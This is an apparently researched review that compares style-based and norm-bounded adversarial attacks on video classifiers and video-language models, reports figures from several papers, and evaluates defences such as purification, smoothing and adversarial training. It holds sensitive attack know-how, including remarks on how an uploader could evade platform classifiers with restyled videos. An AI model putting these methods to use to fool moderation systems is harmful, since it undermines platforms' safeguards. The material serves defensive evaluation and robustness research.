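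The gap between models and people has narrowed most clearly in recognising movement. On noise clips without practice, I3D was 50 points behind people, while Kumar and Giese's network was 16 points behind. Their network does better because it computes optical flow explicitly, which most general-purpose video models don't do.

A newer visual encoder doesn't necessarily bring the same benefit. Kumar and Giese also tested DINOv3, an image encoder from 2025, by averaging its features over the frames of a clip and training a simple classifier on the result. It scored 80.7% on ordinary clips but 24.1% on noise and 20.3% on dots, close to guessing. Averaging discards the order of the frames, so the low scores reflect how the classifier used the encoder more than the quality of its features. A video-language model that samples a few widely spaced frames has a similar handicap, because much of the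 movement is lost before the frames reach the language model.

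## How do style attacks compare with norm-bounded attacks on video models?

Style attacks get a clip mislabelled by changing its look, while norm-bounded attacks add faint noise. In tests on undefended models, Cao and colleagues found that *StyleFool* needed fewer queries than three norm-bounded attacks. A later test, also on undefended models, measured how well altered videos fooled models that the attacker had never queried. Most colour attacks did worse than a norm-bounded attack designed for video.

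### How far does each attack move the video?

Brightening a C3D clip by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255, changes all 602,112 values equally. The change has an l-infinity norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of √(602,112 × 0.1²), or about 78. Painting an 11-by-11-pixel white square on a black wall in every frame has almost the same l2 norm, 76, but an l-infinity norm of 1. Viewers would see the first change as a slightly brighter video and the second as a white square.

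Papers on video attacks often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between the values of two frames. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher PSNR means a smaller change. Brightening by 25.5 levels gives an MSE of 25.5² and a PSNR of 20 dB, and halving the error adds about 6 dB. For clips of the same size, PSNR carries the same information as the l2 norm, so it also rates the brighter clip and the white square almost equally.

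The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two pictures one small window at a time. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] · [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places. Identical pictures score 1. If a window with an average of 100 becomes 25.5 levels brighter, its pattern stays the same, so the second factor is 1. The first is 2 × 100 × 125.5 / (100² + 125.5²), or 0.97. SSIM therefore barely penalises a brightening that PSNR counts as large.

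By both measures, *StyleFool* changed videos much more than norm-bounded attacks did. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, its videos had an average PSNR of 13.0 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 57 levels. Videos from V-BAD, a norm-bounded attack published in 2019, averaged 28.5 dB, or just under 10 levels. The average SSIM was 0.41 for *StyleFool* and 0.79 for V-BAD. The PSNR gap was slightly smaller in untargeted attacks, where *StyleFool* averaged 16.5 dB and V-BAD 30.5 dB.

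Cao and colleagues think it could be unfair to judge an attack that deliberately changes the style by these measures. In their unaltered clips, the first and last frames had an average SSIM of 0.51, and even the first two frames scored only 0.59. Viewers don't mistake ordinary movement for tampering, so a low SSIM is weak evidence that they would notice an attack. PSNR can mislead too, since a strong but smooth flicker can be harder to notice than a faint, abrupt one.

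Only people can settle which kind of change is more visible, and the user studies of *StyleFool* and *LocalStyleFool* didn't include a norm-bounded attack.

### Fewer queries with StyleFool

Cao and colleagues ran *StyleFool* and three norm-bounded attacks on 100 randomly chosen videos from each of UCF-101 and HMDB-51. Each attack received only the top label and its confidence, and failed if it used more than 300,000 queries on a video.

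The rivals search for small pixel changes in different ways:

- The attack labelled "Ilyas", after the first author of the image attack it adapts, searches in the same way as *StyleFool*'s last stage, so Cao and colleagues describe it as *StyleFool* without the style transfer.
- V-BAD takes a first guess at the changes from an image model, splits it into patches, and uses queries to correct the direction of each patch.
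- H-Opt changes only selected frames and the most eye-catching regions within them.

The table shows the results for UCF-101. A ">" marks an average that includes attacks stopped at the limit. Every untargeted attack succeeded.

| Attack | C3D, targeted: success | C3D, targeted: queries | C3D, untargeted: queries | I3D, targeted: success | I3D, targeted: queries | I3D, untargeted: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
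| Ilyas | 62% | >209,847 | 24,202 | 95% | >91,495 | 25,187 |
| V-BAD | 85% | >117,053 | 12,646 | 99% | >56,680 | 10,437 |
| H-Opt | 60% | >228,867 | 19,131 | 31% | >260,463 | 47,008 |
| StyleFool | 100% | 65,066 | 3,811 | 100% | 30,876 | 6,643 |

*StyleFool* needed the fewest queries in every column, and also on HMDB-51. In untargeted attacks, its lead over V-BAD was smallest with I3D on UCF-101 (6,643 queries against 10,437) and largest with C3D on the same dataset (3,811 against 12,646).

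The difference in success rate is less consistent. With 100 videos, V-BAD's 85% success rate against C3D on UCF-101 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 91%, so *StyleFool* was clearly more reliable in that setting. But V-BAD reached the chosen label on 99% of UCF-101 videos with I3D, and on 98% and 100% of HMDB-51 videos with C3D and I3D respectively. Both attacks usually succeeded within the limit, but V-BAD took longer.

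Failed attacks also affect the averages. If each of V-BAD's 15 failures on C3D counts as 300,000 queries, its 85 successes averaged about 84,800, which is much closer to *StyleFool*'s 65,066. This comparison slightly favours V-BAD, because it excludes the videos V-BAD found hardest but keeps the hardest ones for *StyleFool*. Medians would be a better comparison, but the paper doesn't report them.

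*StyleFool*'s averages held up in a second test, which Cao and colleagues ran for *LocalStyleFool* with a new selection of videos and newly trained classifiers. For C3D with UCF-101, the targeted average rose from 65,066 to 73,104 and the untargeted average fell from 3,811 to 3,676. The largest proportional change was in untargeted attacks on C3D with HMDB-51, where the average rose from 1,526 to 2,032, still about half of V-BAD's 4,083. Chance in the choice of videos is therefore unlikely to explain *StyleFool*'s lead.

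### Is the comparison fair?

V-BAD's pixel limit keeps the adversarial video close to the original, while *StyleFool*'s keeps it within 0.05 of a restyled version. The attacker chooses a style that makes the search for an adversarial video easier. In half of the untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, the restyled video already fools the classifier, so no search is needed.

The experiment therefore shows that a classifier is easier to fool when the attacker can first change the video a lot, but not that changing the style is the best way to use that freedom. A norm-bounded attack would also need fewer queries with a looser limit, and *StyleFool*'s last stage gives an idea of how many fewer. When Cao and colleagues raised its limit from 0.05 to 0.10, targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101 took 25,054 queries instead of 65,066. That 61% reduction is larger than the 44% difference between *StyleFool*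 and V-BAD.

A limit of 0.10 would still keep V-BAD's videos far closer to the originals than *StyleFool*'s are, with a PSNR of at least 20 dB compared with 13 dB. But noise of up to 25 levels might bother viewers more than new colours would. A fair test would adjust the attacks until viewers rated their results equally, then compare the number of queries each needed.

H-Opt doesn't seem to have followed the 0.05 limit either. No change within that limit can bring a frame below 26 dB, but H-Opt's videos averaged 23.5 dB in targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101. It made larger changes than V-BAD and still failed more often. Its success rates are low partly because it spends about 15% of its queries choosing a starting video and key frames.

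Cao and colleagues also ran all the rival attacks themselves, and tuned *StyleFool*'s weights on UCF-101 videos with C3D. The paper doesn't describe similar tuning for the others. This matters less for the comparison with Ilyas, because the two attacks share their search method. On C3D with UCF-101, *StyleFool* needed less than a third as many queries as Ilyas in targeted attacks and about a sixth as many in untargeted ones. In targeted attacks, however, the two also start from different videos. Ilyas uses a random video of the target class, while *StyleFool* uses a carefully selected one.

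### Time is a different cost

*StyleFool* uses fewer queries but isn't always faster. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, its search took an average of 10 minutes, compared with 38 for V-BAD. Style transfer added 21 to 28 minutes, for a total of 31 to 38. In untargeted attacks on the same model and dataset, *StyleFool* took 23 to 30 minutes in total, compared with 6 for V-BAD. V-BAD was faster in all four untargeted tests.

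These timings are rough. In targeted attacks on C3D, V-BAD took 59 minutes on HMDB-51 and 38 minutes on UCF-101, even though it used about half as many queries on HMDB-51.

An uploader would probably care more about the number of queries, because a platform could notice thousands of near-identical uploads from one account, whereas style transfer runs unseen on the attacker's own computer. Even *StyleFool*'s average of 3,811 queries for untargeted attacks is very high for someone trying to avoid notice. The paper's most useful result for an uploader may be that some clips need only one query, because the attacker could restyle several videos and see which ones stay up.

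### Other ways to save queries

STDE, the patch attack tested in *LocalStyleFool*, often needs far fewer queries than style or norm-bounded attacks. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, it averaged 2,910 queries, while *StyleFool* averaged 73,104 and *LocalStyleFool* 70,425. STDE also works without the classifier's confidence score, but viewers rated its videos by far the least natural.

Restyling needed fewer queries than patches in untargeted attacks on Kinetics-700. Against the R3D classifier, which a new style alone often fools, *LocalStyleFool* averaged 598 queries, *StyleFool* 724 and the patch attack STDE 1,810.

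Attacks with small pixel changes have also improved since *StyleFool*. *Generating Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Video Recognition Models* (2026) presents one called DBA, which sees only the top label. It starts from a video that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the clip the attacker wants to disguise. At each round, it mixes the two until it finds a video on the decision boundary, where slight noise can tip the label either way. It then adds many noise patterns u to this boundary video and computes

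ĝ = (1/N) · Σ φ(x + δu)·u

where N is the number of patterns, δ is a small constant, and φ is 1 if the video keeps the wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. Patterns that preserve the wrong label therefore count in favour of a direction, and the others count against it. DBA takes a step in the resulting direction, away from the boundary, and repeats the process. Its steps are large at first and get shorter as the two videos converge.

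The paper counts an attack as a success only if the MSE is below a threshold, usually 25. On a scale of 0 to 255, that is a typical error of 5 levels, or a PSNR of 34 dB. DBA met this threshold in 96% of attacks with up to 400,000 queries. Without DBA's adaptive steps, the rate was 6%.

Most of the experiments allowed only 30,000 queries. V-BAD produced no successful videos on C3D within that limit and threshold, even though it used the confidence score. *StyleFool* wasn't in the comparison, but its targeted attacks on C3D averaged 65,066 queries on UCF-101 and 35,232 on HMDB-51, so many would also have exceeded the limit. The ranking of attacks depends heavily on how many queries and how large a change the researchers allow.

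Some tests use measures that rule out style attacks. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of agents to find the regions and moments of a video where a model is most sensitive. Using four video models, they report improving on earlier attacks in both lp norm and average number of queries. A warm colour grade would score badly on the lp norm however natural it looked.

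### Transfer to models the attacker hasn't queried

Gao and colleagues compared transfer attacks on 400 Kinetics-400 videos that all nine of their models labelled correctly. Five of the models are convolutional networks and four are transformers. For each attack, they generated adversarial videos using one model as the surrogate and tested them on the other eight.

The norm-bounded attack in this comparison is Temporal Translation (TT). It computes its pixel changes over several copies of the clip, each shifted in time, so the changes depend less on the surrogate model's exact response to each moment.

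Gao and colleagues compared *ReToMe-VA*, their attack that uses an image generator, with TT and with eight still-image attacks applied frame by frame. Five of the eight are the colour attacks SAE, ReColorAdv, ACE, *ColorFool* and Natural Color Fool. The other three are cAdv, which recolours frames with a network trained to add colour; tAdv, which borrows texture from a picture of another class; and ACA, which alters each frame inside an image generator.

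With the convolutional network Slow-50 as the surrogate, *ReToMe-VA* fooled the other models 54.6% of the time on average. The norm-bounded attack TT came second with 41.9%, followed by ReColorAdv with 40.3% and ACA with 37.4%. The reported averages for the remaining colour attacks ranged from 7.5% for ACE to 30.7% for cAdv. Most style attacks transferred worse than TT, so as a group they are not stronger than norm-bounded attacks.

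The results are more informative when split by type of target. The averages below are calculated from the results for individual models, because the printed averages for SAE, *ColorFool* and Natural Color Fool are two to three points too low.

| Attack built on Slow-50 | Fooled four other convolutional networks | Fooled four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| TT (norm-bounded) | 77.2% | 6.6% |
| ReToMe-VA | 76.6% | 32.6% |
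| ReColorAdv | 71.3% | 9.3% |
| ACA | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| cAdv | 32.6% | 28.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 24.5% | 16.4% |
| SAE | 22.7% | 23.8% |
| ColorFool | 18.1% | 19.8% |
| tAdv | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| ACE | 9.6% | 5.4% |

TT did as well as *ReToMe-VA* on convolutional networks. *ReToMe-VA* did better overall only because of its results on transformers, which TT almost never fooled. Even SAE's random shifts of hue and saturation fooled them more than three times as often as TT did.

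A likely reason is that TT and ReColorAdv follow the surrogate's gradient closely, so their changes exploit details that other convolutional networks share but transformers don't. A large random change of colour isn't fitted to either type of network, so it works about equally badly on both. ACE and tAdv fit this explanation less well because they transferred poorly everywhere, though ACE also penalises large changes.

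R(2+1)D-50 inflates the results of the weaker attacks on convolutional networks. It mislabelled 60.5% of SAE's videos, while the other three convolutional targets mislabelled 9% to 13%. SAE fooled the surrogate only 37.8% of the time. R(2+1)D-50 seems sensitive to almost any change, so a high success rate against it doesn't mean that an attack transfers well.

The choice of surrogate also matters greatly. With the transformer Motionformer as the surrogate, ReColorAdv's average fell from 40.3% to 11.0%, while TT's fell only to 38.7%. TT fooled two other transformers, VTN and TimeSformer, around 90% of the time, but it fooled four of the five convolutional networks at most 13% of the time. *ReToMe-VA* averaged 59.7%, and it beat TT by 9 to 21 percentage points across all five surrogates that Gao and colleagues tried.

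The experiment favours *ReToMe-VA* over the other attacks on appearance because it was the only one designed for video and the colour attacks could pick new colours for each frame. A single colour grade for the whole clip might transfer better or worse, but Gao and colleagues didn't test one. SAE, *ColorFool* and Natural Color Fool each fooled Slow-50 less than 40% of the time, even though it was their surrogate. In tests on photographs, the same attacks fooled ResNet-18 more than 90% of the time. Either video classifiers are harder to fool with colour or the attacks need changes to work on video.

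The comparison, however, included only one norm-bounded attack, TT, from 2022. *ReToMe-VA* is a borderline style attack because it mostly changes fine details, and its success may come more from the generator and the gradient than from anything a viewer would call a new style.

### Quality scores that disagree with viewers

Gao and colleagues also scored the altered frames with automated measures of picture quality. One of these, LPIPS, compares two pictures by the features a neural network computes from them, and a lower score means the pictures are more alike. *ReToMe-VA* scored 0.10, ACE 0.13 and SAE 0.39, the order one would expect from the size of their changes.

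TT and ReColorAdv have identical values in four of the table's five columns: 0.13, 5.46, 50.81 and 58.08. This is probably a copying error, because two such different attacks are unlikely to match to two decimal places on four measures. We therefore can't tell from the table whether TT's noise or ReColorAdv's colours damaged the picture more, which would have been the most direct comparison between a norm-bounded attack and a colour attack.

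Other columns give quality scores computed without the original frames. SAE had the highest score on NIMA-AVA, which is meant to predict how attractive people find a picture, with 5.64 against 5.38 for the unaltered frames. Yet people in a study by Fazlija and colleagues rated SAE's photographs far less real than unmodified ones. *ReToMe-VA* also outscored the unaltered frames on all three measures of this kind. A generator may well sharpen the old, compressed footage in Kinetics, but that doesn't make the frames look more like the original, so these scores are a poor guide to whether an attack would pass unnoticed.

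### Foundation models and video-language models

The comparisons so far mostly involve models from 2021 or earlier. Researchers have since shown that norm-bounded attacks also work on newer systems, often through a part that anyone can download.

Lu and colleagues' TVA attack needs only an open video encoder. It changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels to push the encoder's features away from those of the original video and make the features of neighbouring frames less alike. The attacker doesn't need to know the target model's task or labels.

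The first tests of TVA were on systems that find when each action starts and ends in a long video. On the THUMOS14 dataset, the attack reduced the mean average precision of ActionFormer, which uses the open encoder unchanged, from 50.4 to 0.1. AdaTAD retrains the encoder for the task, but its score still fell from 53.2 to 4.1.

The effect on video-language models was smaller and more uneven. Across 20 kinds of question, TVA changed 42.1% of Video-LLaVA's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 29.5% for I-FGSM, a simpler norm-bounded attack. TVA succeeded on 79.0% of questions about fine-grained actions and 20.0% of those about changes of state. With a limit of 16 levels and without access to either model, it also changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers on action recognition and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's.

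Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, trained a network to produce the pixel changes, so it can alter a video of several minutes in seconds, without a new search for each video. The network learned to make a small open model, InternVL-2.5-1B, misread the frames and give the wrong answer. The researchers then tested the altered videos on seven other models, with pixel changes limited to 16 levels.

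The average quality of the answers fell by 6% to 14%. GPT-4.1 mini's score went from 1.88 to 1.70, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 1.59 to 1.39. The paper's headline improvement of 22.8% is relative to the drops caused by the next best attack, not to the models' original scores. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the attack didn't affect a question about non-Newtonian fluids because the model could answer it from general knowledge. That may be one reason the drops were small.

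These results can't be compared with those for TVA, because Lu and colleagues counted correct answers that became wrong, mostly on multiple-choice questions, while Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade free-form answers. Both papers also tested commercial models that are older than the ones people use now.

Neither paper ran a style attack on these models. Zhang and colleagues mention *ReToMe-VA* but compare their attack only with others that add small pixel changes. The nearest evidence on style comes from the video-text retrieval test, where strong restyling removed nearly all of the accuracy of CLIP4Clip and X-Pool, but that restyling was neither fitted to the models nor limited in how visible it was.

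A style attack might work well on a video-language model because it alters every frame. The model samples only some of the frames, so an attacker who doesn't know which ones has to alter them all. But the model can also describe a scene in many ways, and a change of colour that pushes a classifier from one action to another might only lead the video-language model to add that the footage looks tinted. Running *StyleFool* or a simple colour grade on the same questions as TVA would show which effect is stronger.

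## Which defences work against changes of style?

Most defences for video classifiers are designed for small, irregular changes to the pixels. *StyleFool* also makes large, smooth changes, and Cao and colleagues found that it got past three defences that worked much better against norm-bounded attacks. Defences designed for one type of change, such as a shift in brightness, can work well against it, but researchers have mostly tested them on photographs.

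The table gives the ranges that Cao and colleagues found for C3D and I3D on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. The norm-bounded attacks are Ilyas, V-BAD and H-Opt.

| Defence | What the figure measures | Norm-bounded attacks | StyleFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvIT | How well it tells attacked videos from clean ones (50% is guessing) | 92–99% | 52–58% |
| ComDefend | Attacked videos that get their correct label back | 74–95% | 34–53% |
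| Randomised smoothing | Attacked videos that the classifier labels correctly | 34–52% | 7–13% |

Cao and colleagues don't describe adapting the videos to any of these defences. An attacker who adapted them could probably lower the figures in both columns.

### Looking for frames that disagree

AdvIT uses optical flow to predict a frame from the frames before it, then compares the classifier's outputs for the predicted and real frames. Noise fitted to one frame doesn't move with the objects in the scene, so the prediction scrambles the noise and the two outputs differ. The table gives AdvIT's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random attacked video a higher suspicion score than a random clean one.

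*StyleFool* changes the style of neighbouring frames consistently. If it turns a shirt orange in one frame, the shirt is also orange in the next, so the predicted frame misleads the classifier in the same way as the real one. The attack's last stage adds noise that can differ between frames, but Cao and colleagues think it adds too little to make the attack detectable.

A single colour grade for the whole clip should be at least as hard for AdvIT to detect. A flickering attack might be easier to detect, since its tint changes from frame to frame, but the test didn't include one.

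### Removing small noise

ComDefend uses one neural network to compress the video and another to rebuild it, with random noise added in between. This tends to remove faint patterns that don't belong to the scene. But the noise averages zero, so it can't reverse a change of colour, such as a red shirt made orange.

ComDefend's results of around 50% for I3D are much better than chance, although Cao and colleagues describe them as close to a blind guess. A random choice among 101 actions would be right about 1% of the time. ComDefend may have removed the small pixel changes that *StyleFool* makes last but left the new style in place. That would restore the correct label only for clips that the style alone didn't push over the decision boundary. In untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, slightly under half the clips were of this kind, and ComDefend recovered 36% for that model and dataset.

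### What a certificate promises

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many copies of a clip, each with different random noise, and returns the label that wins most often. A small change to the clip can't shift the vote by much, so a clear win comes with a guarantee. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of the vote for the top label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Cao and colleagues used 10,000 copies and a σ of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the top label wins by 90% to 10%, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.32.

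A change with an l2 norm below R can't alter the smoothed classifier's answer, apart from a small chance that the certificate is wrong because the program estimates the vote from a sample. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, and it doesn't cover larger changes.

A radius of 0.32 is tiny for a C3D clip. Spread evenly over all 602,112 values, it allows a change of about a tenth of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary video file to store. Brightening the clip by 0.1, or about 25 levels, has an l2 norm of about 78. Changing every value by 0.05, the limit for most of the norm-bounded attacks in the test, has a norm of about 39. Both changes are far outside the certified radius.

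The smoothed classifiers still labelled 34% to 52% of the norm-bounded videos correctly. This is probably because the random noise disrupted the attackers' patterns, whereas it left *StyleFool*'s new colours in place. The certificate can't be the reason. *StyleFool* makes changes that the certificate never covered, so it doesn't break the certificate, although Cao and colleagues say it does.

Stronger noise would increase the radius but also obscure more of the scene. Even at σ = 0.25, the smoothed C3D labelled only 66% of unaltered UCF-101 clips correctly, compared with about 85% for the undefended model.

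### Purifying a video with an image generator

Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. The generator has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it tends to restore the scene without the attacker's pattern.

Broad changes of colour can survive purification. If the purifier adds noise with a typical size of 50 levels, the noise hides a change of 8 levels to a single pixel. Over a wall of 10,000 pixels, however, the noise averages out to about half a level, so a tint of 40 levels is still clear in the generator's input.

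Gao and colleagues tested their attack *ReToMe-VA* and nine others against DiffPure, a defence of this kind, and four simpler ones: JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, reducing the number of colour levels, and a network trained to remove adversarial noise. The attacker used Slow-50 to make every video and did not account for the defences. The table shows how often, on average, the videos fooled eight other models. The undefended averages are calculated from the results for each model.

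| Attack | No defence | Random resizing and padding | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT (norm-bounded) | 41.9% | 29.5% | 12.6% |
| ReToMe-VA | 54.6% | 51.0% | 41.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 40.3% | 29.1% | 15.7% |
| ACA | 37.4% | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| cAdv | 30.7% | 30.2% | 38.1% |
| SAE | 23.3% | 25.0% | 37.3% |
| Natural Color Fool | 20.5% | 22.3% | 32.2% |
| ColorFool | 18.9% | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| tAdv | 10.8% | 10.6% | 15.7% |
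| ACE | 7.5% | 9.3% | 20.7% |

DiffPure stopped most of the TT attacks that had succeeded without it, but SAE, *ColorFool*, Natural Color Fool, cAdv, ACE and the texture attack tAdv all fooled the models more often with DiffPure than without it.

Purification may cause some of these errors itself. Every model labelled all 400 videos correctly before the attacks, but Gao and colleagues' table has no row for clean videos after purification. TT's 12.6% is a rough upper limit on the errors that purification causes, because it also includes any that the attack still causes. If purification made the models mislabel 12.6% of the videos they would otherwise get right, SAE's rate would rise from 23.3% to about 33%, *ColorFool*'s to 29% and ACE's to 19%. The actual figures are only slightly higher, so damage from purification could account for most of the increase. It can't account for all of the colour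 attacks' success, since even without that damage SAE would have fooled the models about a quarter of the time.

Like TT, ReColorAdv lost most of its success. Both attacks follow the surrogate's gradient closely, so they may depend on details that purification destroys. But ReColorAdv's results need caution, because its averages for JPEG compression and reduced colour levels (29.84% and 35.53%) are identical to ACA's. Each average combines 3,200 results, so two exact matches are more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence. The finding that colour attacks survive purification doesn't depend on ReColorAdv, because four other colour attacks stayed above 30%.

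### Newer defences for video

*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first diffusion purifier designed for video. It uses a video generator and adds the same noise pattern to every frame to keep the scene consistent over time. As it removes the noise, it produces seven cleaned versions of the video, pushing each away from the attacked original while penalising differences between neighbouring frames. The classifier labels all seven, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

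The attacks in Jiang and colleagues' main comparison were norm-bounded, and in most experiments they changed each pixel by at most 4 levels. One of them, PGD, follows the classifier's gradient within this limit. On UCF-101, PGD lowered the NL classifier's accuracy from 100% to 8.9%, and *VideoPure* raised it to 94.1%. Across the two classifiers and two datasets, *VideoPure* kept the correct label for 91% to 98% of clean videos. DiffPure, using the same video generator, did so for 93% to 98%, so purification causes some errors even on clean videos.

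The comparison also included adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get round it. With a defence that shuffles the order of the frames, for example, NL was 84.1% accurate against ordinary PGD but only 12.9% accurate against an adaptive version.

*VideoPure*'s results against adaptive attacks look too good. NL's accuracy was 96% on clean videos and 94.1% under ordinary PGD, but 100% under adaptive PGD. An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore that knowledge, so adaptive attacks should never do worse than ordinary ones. *VideoPure* is designed to make the attacker's gradient hard to follow, and these attacks seem to have moved in unhelpful directions. These particular attacks failed, but a better search might still succeed.

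Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked videos. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to classifiers that contain several networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which one handles each clip. The adapted training strengthens the router first, then the weakest experts, and finally the whole system.

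On UCF-101, this training raised accuracy under PGD with a limit of 8 levels to 36.4%, compared with 19.2% for ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy on clean videos also rose, from 49.2% to 54.3%, but was still low. The attacks in Wang and colleagues' main experiments all had norm limits, so these results don't show whether the training would help against a new colour or texture.

### Training on changes of colour

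Zhao and colleagues measured how well protection against pixel noise also protects against colour changes. They trained one classifier on small pixel changes and another on pictures altered by their colour filter, AdvCF. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Norm-bounded attack | AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| With norm-bounded attacks | 86.7% | 49.6% | 16.5% |
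| With AdvCF | 87.2% | 5.5% | 54.0% |

Each kind of training worked against its own attack. Training on pixel noise also helped a little against colour filters, but training on colour filters did not help against pixel noise. Both lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by more than eight percentage points. The classifier trained with AdvCF also became less accurate when the filters were stronger, or had more adjustable segments, than those in its training.

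A defender could train on both colour grades and pixel noise, but an attacker could still combine them. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that the combination allows changes that neither attack could make alone. Suppose a colour grade can brighten a picture by up to 10%, and pixel noise can change each value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Together they can raise a value of 0.80 to 0.91, while the grade alone can raise it only to 0.88 and the noise alone only to 0.83.

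By combining ReColorAdv with other attacks, Laidlaw and Feizi lowered the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 3.6%, and that of another, trained with TRADES to resist small pixel changes, to 5.7%. *StyleFool* also combines a large change of appearance with small pixel changes, which it makes last, so training only on restyled videos might not defend against them.

A defender could instead train on any change within a limit on a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, which compares features rather than pixels. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed this in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues report that it gives some protection against several kinds of hard-to-notice attack.

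Changes of style can be much larger than that. Gao and colleagues measured an average LPIPS of 0.32 for Natural Color Fool, 0.38 for *ColorFool* and 0.39 for SAE, compared with 0.10 for *ReToMe-VA*. A limit loose enough to include them might, like a large norm ball, also include changes of meaning.

### Certificates for named changes

A certificate can cover large changes if it measures them by a property such as brightness instead of by distance in pixels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) replaces the random pixel noise of ordinary smoothing with random changes of brightness, contrast or blur. For brightness, the classifier labels many randomly brightened and darkened copies of a picture, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The certificate then gives a range of brightness within which that prediction is guaranteed not to change.

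This works because two brightness shifts add up to a single one. If an attacker brightens a picture by 10% of the full range and the defence then adds a random 20%, the total shift is 30%. The attack therefore only moves the centre of the random shifts, and the formula for R applies again, with σ as the spread of the brightness shifts. With a σ of 0.4 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certificate covers shifts of up to 51% of the full range. On a C3D clip, a shift that large would have an l2 norm of nearly 400, while the same vote with pixel noise gives a radius of 0.32.

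Li and colleagues tested their method on 500 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the guarantee covers the whole range in the table.

| Change | Ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy with TSS |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 18.4% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 0.0% | 61.4% |
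| Gaussian blur | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Blur, sideways or vertical shift, brightness and contrast, over smaller ranges | 4.0% | 32.8% |

The ordinary classifier labelled 74.4% of unaltered pictures correctly. Protection against brightness changes lowered this to 72.2%, and protection against blur lowered it to 59.2%. Certifying one ImageNet picture took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds, so a platform could hardly certify every upload. It could use the vote without computing a certificate, which would take less computation but still require many runs of the classifier.

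The brightness guarantee also assumes that pixel values can exceed their normal range. Adding 102 levels to a pixel at 200 should give 302, but an ordinary video file stores 255. Two different bright colours can then become the same, and subtracting 102 doesn't restore them. Li and colleagues certify the change without this clipping, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to a saved file with blown-out highlights.

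The method should extend to a video in which every frame gets the same change in brightness and contrast, because the attacker still chooses only two numbers. It wouldn't cover the flickering attack, which changes the tint of each frame separately. It wouldn't cover style transfer either, because no short list of numbers describes all the ways of restyling a video.

### Taking the colour out

A simpler defence is to remove the colour from the video before classifying it. Zhao and colleagues found that converting attacked photographs to grey stopped more of the colour attacks than JPEG compression, resizing or a filter that smooths out isolated pixels. The conversion was least effective against ReColorAdv, probably because that attack changes brightness more than colour.

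The conversion also discards useful information, and Laidlaw and Feizi found that it lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

Colour normalisation removes less. For example, a program can divide every red value by the video's average red value, and do the same for green and blue. If a colour grade makes all the reds 20% stronger, the average also rises by 20%, so the division cancels the change. People make a similar correction for coloured light.

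Normalisation of this kind would take little compute, but it can't undo a bent tone curve, a recoloured lawn or a new texture. It would also make a green forest look greyer, which could make a classifier less accurate if it needs the colour to recognise the scene. An attacker who knew about the normalisation could choose a change that it doesn't cancel.

### Can a defender prepare for every style?

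Cao and colleagues argue that adversarial training would do little against *StyleFool*, because an attacker can take a style from almost any image and the defender can't predict which. For *LocalStyleFool*, they add that the defender also doesn't know which regions the attacker will restyle. They didn't test adversarial training against either attack.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that training on some styles also protects against others, which would mean a defender doesn't have to list every style. They trained a classifier on random blur, shifts, brightness and contrast, then tested it on about 20 kinds of damage, including fog, snow and frost, at the highest strength. Its accuracy was 67.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet the gain was much smaller, from 18.3% to 21.9%.

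AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered pictures, did better on ImageNet, at 25.7%. But Li and colleagues could certify none of its ImageNet answers against combined changes in blur, shift, brightness and contrast. Varied training pictures can therefore help with ordinary damage without guaranteeing protection against an attacker who searches for the worst case. Neither test included restyled pictures, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that protection against one kind of attack may barely carry over to another.

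The attacker can't use just any style, however. *StyleFool* selects styles with colours close to the video's own so that viewers will accept the result. A defender could run the same selection program on the training videos and restyle them in the same way. This would cover the styles such an attacker is most likely to use, though not every possible style.

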